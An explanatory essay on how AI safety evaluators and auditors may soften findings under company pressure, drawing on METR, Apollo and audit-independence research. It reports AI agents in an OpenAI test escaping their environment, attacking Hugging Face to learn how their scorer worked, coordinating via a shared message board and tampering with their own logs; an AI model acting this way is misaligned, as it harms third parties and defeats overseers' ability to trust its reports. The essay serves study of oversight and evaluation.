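# Pressure on AI safety evaluators and auditors to soften unwelcome findings

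## Who tests AI systems for danger, and how can a finding be softened?

AI safety evaluators test AI systems for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm. For instance, they check whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it works against the people who run it. Their findings inform decisions about releasing the model, safeguarding it and using it inside the company that built it. Most evaluators depend on that company for access to the model, funding or employment. The worry is that this dependence will lead them to understate what they find, and that outsiders won't be able to tell.

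### The people who do the testing

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions. METR publishes for the public, governments and companies. Its *Updates* cover pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a three-week attack by a METR employee on Anthropic's internal monitoring, and written testimony to the US Senate. METR also reviews risk reports, in which companies use evidence to argue how much risk their own AI systems pose.

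Apollo Research focuses on whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. It is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, along with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings. An outside evaluator described as independent can therefore be writing chiefly for the public or chiefly for the company.

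Government bodies also test models, and the main ones in the English-speaking world are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes automated tests that take one or two weeks, including the write-up, and expert attacks on a model that can take several more weeks. The results help officials prepare for new risks and help the developer repair weak safeguards. The institute's staff did not think such tests could certify a model as safe, because the science was too young.

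Companies also hire red teams, which can be firms or individual specialists, to attack a system on purpose and find its weaknesses before others do. OpenAI, for example, asks experts in a field to try a model on real tasks from their work and give structured input to the company's own assessment. The client reads this input first, and the public may see only a line about it in the client's document. Red teaming can overlap with third-party evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, red-teams Anthropic's models under an agreement that also covers testing safeguards and whether models behave as intended.

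Companies also have internal safety staff, who usually know the most. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and a fresh view. Internal staff both write and criticise the risk reports. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review of it, along with five passages missing from the public version. The first people to read such work are the managers who decide whether to release a model, with what protections and, lately, how fast to train. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the part of training that works by trial and reward, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

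### What counts as softening

A softened finding is a conclusion reported more mildly, more narrowly, later or less prominently than the evaluator's evidence warrants. A finding can be softened whatever the motive, and even if every statement in the report is true. The definition covers an evaluator who tones down a sentence to please a client, one who sincerely came to believe the milder version, and a company that cuts the key paragraph from someone else's report.

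Suppose a team tests an invented model, Heron, on a copy of a hospital's computer network. With two hours per attempt, Heron breaks in on 2 of 20 tries. With two days, it breaks in on 11 of 20. The company's previous model, given the same two days, never got in. The team has all of this before the release date. The result could still reach the public in any of these ways:

| Form of softening | What happens to the Heron result |
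|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The team publishes the two-hour trials and leaves out the two-day trials as "beyond the scope of this assessment". |
| Mild wording | Both results appear, under a summary that Heron "shows some emerging capability". |
| Convenient threshold | After seeing the results, the team defines "dangerous" as breaking in on 60% of tries. Heron, at 55%, passes. |
| Omitted comparison | The team reports 11 of 20 but leaves out the previous model's zero, so readers miss the jump. |
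| Redaction | The company removes the two-day result as confidential. The sentence calling the risk manageable stays. |
| Delay | A full and accurate report comes out four months after Heron's release. |
| Non-publication | The report goes to the company and no further. The public never learns that anyone ran the test. |

The threshold row is the least obvious. AI companies define in advance the levels of capability at which they will take a risk more seriously, so a finding can sound calm or alarming depending on which level the writer measures it against. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It put both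 judgments in one sentence at the top of the summary, although the first alone would have been accurate and much more comfortable for Anthropic.

### Corrections, secrets and honest doubt

Many changes that make a report milder are correct. Evaluators misread logs and misunderstand how a company's systems fit together, and company staff are often the only people who can point this out. METR sent a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to the four companies it covered one week before publication, and made small edits for accuracy, or to add information, in response to their comments. METR (2026) went further with its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, publishing the original and updated versions side by side with an appendix on the differences. The original had concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.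 Readers can judge whether each change corrected a mistake or softened the criticism, which they could not do with only one version.

Security is another good reason to leave things out. If Heron got into the hospital network through an unknown flaw, the report should not describe that flaw. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn about unreleased products. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by codename.

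Redactions of commercial secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety: malicious actors could use some of it, and some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In practice the two reasons can be hard to separate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety measure, since faster rivals leave less time for precautions. It could equally be ordinary protection of a trade secret, and quite possibly it was both. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a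 table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It is useful for readers to know that most of the supporting evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions against it.

Apollo Research sees this kind of arrangement as part of the purpose of outside assessment, because it lets a developer gain credibility without making sensitive material public. The evaluator examines the material and reports only the conclusion, so the value of the report depends on how much reason readers have to trust the evaluator.

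Honest uncertainty can also look like softening. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended), but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator who writes "we are unsure" may be reporting exactly what the evidence supports. In the October assessment at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it.

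The team may have chosen the phrase "shows some emerging capability" to keep the company friendly. It may have started with something harsher and then found a fault in the two-day trials. Or it may never have had two days with the model. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. In that last case the weak result is all the evidence there is, so by the definition above nobody has softened anything, though the public is no better informed. Because the wording is the same in each case, a reader would need the raw results, the earlier drafts and the reason for every change to tell them apart. A finished report seldom contains more than part of the raw results.

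METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report shows that softening a finding can be hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. METR wrote that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A careful editor would cut such a claim from any report, but METR mentioned this while explaining how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls. Outsiders can't tell how much those relationships influenced the cuts.

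### The Hugging Face attack and the September pledges

The current argument about evaluators goes back to July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) describes the attack in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which its builders suspected were impossible. The agents ran on an internal research prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. They used a file-sharing system as a message board to trade tips, and found a way onto the internet. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13.

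When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. The company found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published 91 pages on an investigation that OpenAI had requested and limited to July 7–13. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They also found that the agents broke in to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce an answer to any task, but they wanted to pass those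 answers off as honest ones, and they tampered with the logs of their own actions for the same reason. Early coverage, including that of Fortune (2026), had wrongly said that they broke in to steal the test answers.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that treating the incident as a story of machines gone rogue is wrong and distracts from the real problem. In a September 9 letter quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the incident.

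That same month the heads of both companies offered to let in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development because of the incident and the speed at which AI now helps to build its successors. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies also promised to let evaluators publish freely, but Reuters'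 sources said that in early October both were still seeking strict control over publication.

The pledges have led to real arrangements. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, and by October 15 it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's four agreements followed on November 16. Mowshowitz welcomed these agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen its partners well, but he judged that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised in September.

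An embedded evaluator gets far better evidence than one who tests a finished model from outside, but has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. Access is one source of pressure, because companies open their private models voluntarily and, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." Money is another. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Hostility from politicians and the public is a third source, because people who warn about AI risk are used to being called alarmists, and an evaluator with bad news may expect the same reception.

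## Why would an honest evaluator lean toward the answer its client wants?

Evaluators who depend on a company may conclude, more or less knowingly, that a blunt report would hurt them more than a mild one. Or they may hope that the comfortable answer is true and read ambiguous evidence that way without noticing. Safeguards such as penalties and checks can deter calculated softening, but they do much less to change the findings of evaluators who sincerely believe their mild conclusions. Most of the evidence on both kinds of softening comes from auditors of company accounts and factory pollution, whose work only partly resembles AI evaluation.

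### When a mild report costs less

Four quantities enter the calculation. A blunt report carries some chance of losing future work, and that work has a value. A softened report carries some chance of exposure, and exposure would damage the evaluator's reputation. An evaluator who cared about nothing else would soften a finding whenever

chance of losing work × value of that work > chance of exposure × loss of reputation.

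Suppose future contracts with Heron's developer are worth $3 million to the team that tested Heron, the invented model that broke into a copy of a hospital's network. If a blunt report makes losing those contracts 20 percentage points more likely, it costs the team $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 4% chance of coming to light, and this would cost the team $10 million in work from people who no longer trusted it, the softened report costs $400,000 on average. The softened report is cheaper as long as the chance of exposure is below 6%.

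Changing the invented numbers shows what different arrangements could do:

| Arrangement | Average cost of a blunt report | Average cost of a softened report | Cheaper report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays the team | 20% × $3m = $600,000 | 4% × $10m = $400,000 | Softened |
| A central body picks and pays the team | 2% × $3m = $60,000 | 4% × $10m = $400,000 | Blunt |
| The developer picks and pays, but a second team often repeats the tests | 20% × $3m = $600,000 | 20% × $10m = $2,000,000 | Blunt |
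| The same repeat tests, in a market where few clients mind leniency | 20% × $3m = $600,000 | 20% × $2m = $400,000 | Softened |

Central payment lowers an evaluator's risk of losing work only if the central body also picks the evaluator. A developer that keeps the choice can replace a blunt team with a more lenient one, no matter who pays. Repeat checks make leniency more likely to be exposed, but they discourage it only if exposure harms the evaluator. Where clients prefer leniency, a reputation for it may even attract business.

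Future work gives AI evaluators access to models as well as fees. Even if a central fund paid the fees, an evaluator would still need the company's permission to test its next unreleased model, so it would have nearly as much to lose. Few developers work at the frontier, so each controls a large share of the models worth testing. Evaluators also risk serious damage to their reputations if they are caught softening findings, because their work is useful only if people believe it, but the chance of exposure is probably low while the company holds most of the evidence.

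Companies' choice of evaluators can soften what the public reads even if no evaluator considers how a harsh report might affect its contracts. If ten honest teams differ in strictness and companies tend to renew with the milder ones, after a few years the mild teams will have the access, experience and contracts, even though each has reported exactly what it thought. Financial auditing has the conditions for this to happen. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) cite research finding that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They concede that there is only indirect evidence that hiring and firing lower audit quality. They also point out that a large accounting firm may not need any one client, but the career of the partner who handles that client's account depends heavily on it.

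### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of changing these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each of these plants chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

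Formal safeguards barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator revoke auditors' licences for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

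Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else during the audit years 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new scheme and left the rest under the old one. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
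- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits came unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

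Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors, to test how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but in the back-checks 59% were over it. Auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that band. A reading there passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

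The new scheme cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both schemes at once, 15 of them in the second year, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new scheme. The improvement therefore can't be explained only by better auditors choosing the better-paid work. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme, where 39% of particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

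About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was only slightly over. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old scheme. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

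The experiment can't show how much each part of the scheme contributed, because random assignment, payment from the pool, the higher fee and the back-checks all began together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Accuracy bonuses came a year later, and reported pollution at plants in the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as they began. That hints at the bonuses' effect, but the researchers had not randomised this change, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues thought that several parts would fail alone. If a pool paid auditors but didn't assign them at random, plants could still shop for a lenient one. Auditors would also still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Raising fees without back-checks would mean paying more for the same bad work.

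Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but they believe the underlying conflict exists in every market for outside audits, including credit ratings. AI evaluation has the same conflict but lacks much of what made the remedy possible in Gujarat. Plants there had a legal duty to submit an audit, so a plant that disliked its assigned auditor could not go without one. AI companies mostly give evaluators access to their private models voluntarily. The Gujarat scheme also had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year and 34 in its second. With only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, a random draw would often pick the one the company would have chosen anyway. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and for complex cases like that, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments lasting longer than a year.

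Back-checks work much better for some AI findings than for others. A second team with the same access could repeat Heron's two-day trials and see whether it also got in about 11 times out of 20. But no instrument measures whether the sentence "the risk is very low" is correct. Two careful teams could read the same logs and disagree about it, and a regulator that docked the pay of the team with the less typical answer might only teach evaluators to agree with each other. Many of the Gujarat auditors were also apparently making numbers up, which is cruder than the softening AI evaluators might practise. A reform that stops fabrication may do less to stop an evaluator from picking the milder of two defensible sentences.

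### Auditors who meant what they said

An evaluator who leans toward the client's answer may not know that the client influenced them. Moore and colleagues proposed in 2006 that this is the normal case. They argued that pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most professionals never notice them, a process they called "moral seduction." Their paper bases this theory on earlier research and reports no new experiment. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence for it and find more fault with evidence against it. They do this even when they are trying to be fair, so outsiders can learn very little from a professional's sincere assurance of independence.

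The theory also explains how small concessions could grow. One year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year, objecting would mean admitting a mistake, so the auditor overlooks a practice slightly past the edge. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation and hoping the client will fix it, and by the fourth both are hiding what happened in earlier years. Moore and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The threat of punishment does little to stop this escalation, because an auditor who speaks up takes a certain loss now to avoid a later one that might never come.

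Companies release new models often, so an AI evaluator could go through the same process quickly. Suppose the Heron team accepts a lenient definition of "dangerous" for one model because the case is borderline. If it applies a stricter definition to the next model, readers will ask why the team passed the last one.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of the theory on working professionals. They gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The official rules did not clearly settle any of the problems. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. All of them then judged whether the company's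 accounting complied with the rules, which does not depend on who is asking.

Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21% of the time. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.037) but modest, at a little over a third of a standard deviation. Auditors working for the company also gave figures of their own that were more favorable to it, but this difference was too small to rule out chance.

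These auditors leaned toward the client's preferred answer even though they had no real client, no fee at stake and nobody to answer to. They were also on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. A real client might well exert a stronger pull, but real auditors also face lawsuits, which the experiment did not simulate.

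Half of the auditors in the experiment worked out their own answer before they saw the company's. This is a popular remedy, but it made no detectable difference. The 2006 paper had suggested that it might help, because people go along with someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. For AI evaluators who review a company's risk report, drafting their own assessment before they open the company's may be sensible for other reasons, but this experiment gives no sign that it would remove the lean.

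Two further experiments looked for the cause. In the first, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over an invented company and an adviser for each. All four read the same information. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers could earn a bonus if their private estimate came within $3 million of that. The bonus gave them a reason to drop the client's point of view, but they couldn't do it. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

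The advisers knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated by how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their figures by about $130,000, but their figures were on average $4.2 million below the professors'. It made no significant difference whether an adviser earned a flat fee, a payment tied to the sale price or a chance of future business from the client.

The second experiment, with another 112 people, paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some advisers never met their client, some sat beside them and some chatted with them for a few minutes. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness had no significant effect. More than half of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were right.

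The experiments found no effect of pay or closeness, but this is weak evidence that neither matters. Each experiment had 56 advisers spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A few minutes' conversation is also a poor stand-in for the four months that Apollo's staff will spend inside OpenAI. The main result is more reliable. People on a flat fee, with nothing to gain from pleasing their client, still leaned the client's way. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund could therefore remove the deliberate reason for softening findings but leave the unconscious one, particularly if the evaluators still thought of the company as their client.

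These advisers began by openly taking a side, which an evaluator is not supposed to do. They may also have kept their private figures close to their public ones to avoid looking hypocritical. The closest match in AI is probably a red team that spends weeks helping a developer repair its safeguards and then has to say whether they are good enough.

Ambiguity allows this kind of bias, and AI evaluation has plenty of ambiguity. Accounting has detailed rules, yet the auditors disagreed over problems those rules had failed to settle. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for some of their most important questions. An evaluator's wishes could therefore affect AI findings more than audit opinions, although these experiments don't show by how much.

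The same mechanism could also make an evaluator too harsh. In these experiments, people's judgments drifted toward whoever they were working for, and many AI evaluators also answer to donors, colleagues and readers who worry about AI and would be suspicious of a reassuring report. The 2006 paper recommends making professionals answer to people whose respect they need and whose opinions they cannot guess. That would counter a lean in either direction, but such people may be hard to find in a field as small and argumentative as AI safety.

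### Does it help to declare the conflict?

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, and some of the rules for AI evaluators rely on it too. Disclosure is meant to make readers discount advice from someone with a conflict. This works only if readers know roughly how much to discount and if disclosure doesn't change the advice itself.

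Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. The details are in Cain's dissertation of the same name. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each of six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and then wrote their own guess. Estimators always earned more for accuracy, and in one condition so did their advisers. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of these the estimator saw this disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion.

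The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, advisers with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and advisers with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Advisers also gave private estimates, so the researchers could measure how far each suggestion departed from what the adviser believed. The average exaggeration was $3.32 with an undisclosed conflict and more than $7 with a disclosed one.

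Cain and colleagues offer two reasons. Advisers who expect readers to discount their figure may raise it to compensate. And once readers have been warned, exaggerating can feel fair, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Readers also discounted biased advice by less than they should have. Another experiment in the dissertation shows how hard discounting can be. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. Students' answers moved strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

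Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) revisited both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again found that disclosure backfired. A later replication partly supported the main result. When new participants repeated the study's task of advising on house sale prices, advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure than without it, but the expected effects on the people they advised did not appear reliably. Disclosure left those people financially worse off only in the pooled data from the original and the repeat.

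Sah and Feiler (2020) list three studies that found the opposite, with disclosure improving the advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that such experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. Cain has an obvious stake in the original finding, but the objection fits the auditor experiments' results, since disclosure can hardly shame people who don't know they are biased.

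Moral licensing also looks less general than it once did. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found moderate evidence for it when other people were watching and, after correcting for unpublished results, none when they weren't. AI evaluators publish under their own names, so the effect could still apply to them.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may not be needed when advisers compete for clients. In their experiment, however, the clients relied on the advice themselves and could drop an adviser who had a record of misleading people. The public relies on AI evaluations, but the company usually chooses the evaluator, so competition could just as well reward lenient evaluators.

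A reader of a heavily redacted AI report is in roughly the position of the estimators, who saw the jar from three feet away for ten seconds. A reader who learns that the company paid for the work has a reason to trust the report less, but doesn't know how much less or on which points. Disclosing the state of the evidence is more useful. METR did this with the table in its October assessment, and nothing in the coin-jar experiments is evidence against doing so.

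The alternative is to give readers an adviser without the conflict. Robertson (2011) found that, for lay people who rely on expert advice, having an unbiased adviser improved decisions more than anything else did. He suggests second opinions and "blinding", or keeping experts from knowing whose interests their answer will serve. Parts of AI evaluation could be blinded. Someone who grades records of a model's behaviour doesn't need to know which company built the model or which verdict the company wants, provided the model's outputs don't reveal its name. An evaluator embedded in the company's offices will know both.

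## What can a company do to a report that depends on its access?

An AI company usually decides which of its models outside evaluators see, which employees they can question and which facts must stay out of the public report. These powers can make a report milder than the full evidence would justify, even if the evaluators are impartial and nobody at the company asks them to hold back. Since 2023 evaluators have won much more control over their own text, and some can now tell the public what a company withheld from them, but companies still control most of the evidence.

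### How the terms changed between 2023 and 2026

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could examine | What the company could do to the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | Two models, in confidence | Hold the evaluators to confidentiality |
| Later tests of new models | Models and free use of them | Review and approve certain reports |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Four companies' best internal models, and private information about how they used and monitored AI | Remove or anonymise non-public facts, or leave silently, but not approve the text |
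| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 records of agents' work, during six days at OpenAI | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic's embedded programme with METR, from October 2026 | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Redact within set categories, but not veto publication |
| OpenAI's embedded pilots, from November 2026 | Selected models, records and staff, which differ by evaluator | Redact confidential information and, for Transluce, bar results on internal-only models |

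ARC Evals, the team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, ran the 2023 pilots. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen exercises on named models between those pilots and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three involved no company and tested DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR needed nobody's permission to test those, but the leading American companies keep their best models on their own computers.

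Some of the partnerships required METR to submit its report for the company's review and approval. A right of approval can lead to a softer report even if the company never refuses anything. If the reviewer suggests milder wording, an evaluator who wants to publish before the model's release may accept it because arguing would take longer. A slow review also delays the findings.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up the right to approve METR's public Frontier Risk Report, but they decided which of their non-public facts METR could reveal. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about its own use of AI. METR then wrote a private report for each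 company, as well as the public one.

Companies could remove or anonymise facts about themselves in METR's report. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It did not note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

The companies could also leave before publication without anyone telling the public. Each company kept this right until it approved the use of its non-public information, so it could read its own private report before deciding. Suppose the developer of the invented model Heron had joined as a fifth company, read its private report and left. The public report would have covered only the other four, and even if every sentence in it were true, readers would have come away with too favourable a picture of the industry. The four named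 companies stayed, but the public cannot know whether another one left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

OpenAI had more control over that August's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could cover, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. The investigators accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI agreed beforehand that they could describe the general scope and terms of the work.

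Good relations with a company can make a report more accurate as well as gentler. The investigators' visit to OpenAI was originally planned to last two days. Their first report to the company raised questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days to answer those questions. Their second report pointed out gaps, and OpenAI had them back again and gave them a fuller set of records. They learned only on this third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.

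On paper, Anthropic's embedded programme gives evaluators the widest access of any of these arrangements. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

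Three weeks after that announcement, METR published its October assessment of Anthropic and reported that the company had a broader right to redact any non-public information, so it could remove most of the key evidence. METR may have done this work under a separate agreement, in which case the narrow categories may not have been tested in practice yet. If the same agreement applied, the categories are much wider in practice than they sound.

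OpenAI's November agreements differ by evaluator. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests by the nonprofit Transluce, starting in early December, and warns that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

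### Control over what evaluators see

A company that chooses the scope of an evaluation can soften the findings while every sentence in the report stays accurate. OpenAI has described its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods. Choosing their own methods gives testers less independence if the company picks the material they examine.

In its pilot, Apollo is assessing four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive for subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute either claim, but finding none in a small sample does little to confirm them. Suppose a model learned to deceive its overseers in one of ten training stages. Evaluators who examine one stage at random will miss the problem nine times out of ten. If the company picks the stage, the odds could be worse, even if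 it means well. It might offer the stage with the most complete records to save the evaluators time, and quite likely nothing went wrong in that stage.

Apollo already thinks its sample is too small. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive answer. Apollo could honestly report an inconclusive result, but the statement "the evaluators found no evidence of subversion" would also be true and would be more likely to appear in a headline.

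The scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, earlier incidents during training and a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could examine the agents closely but were not asked to judge the company. Readers had to rely on OpenAI's report to learn how well it had handled the attack, and the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. These limits were reasonable for a few days' work, and METR stated them near the start, but they excluded the subject on which OpenAI had the most to lose.

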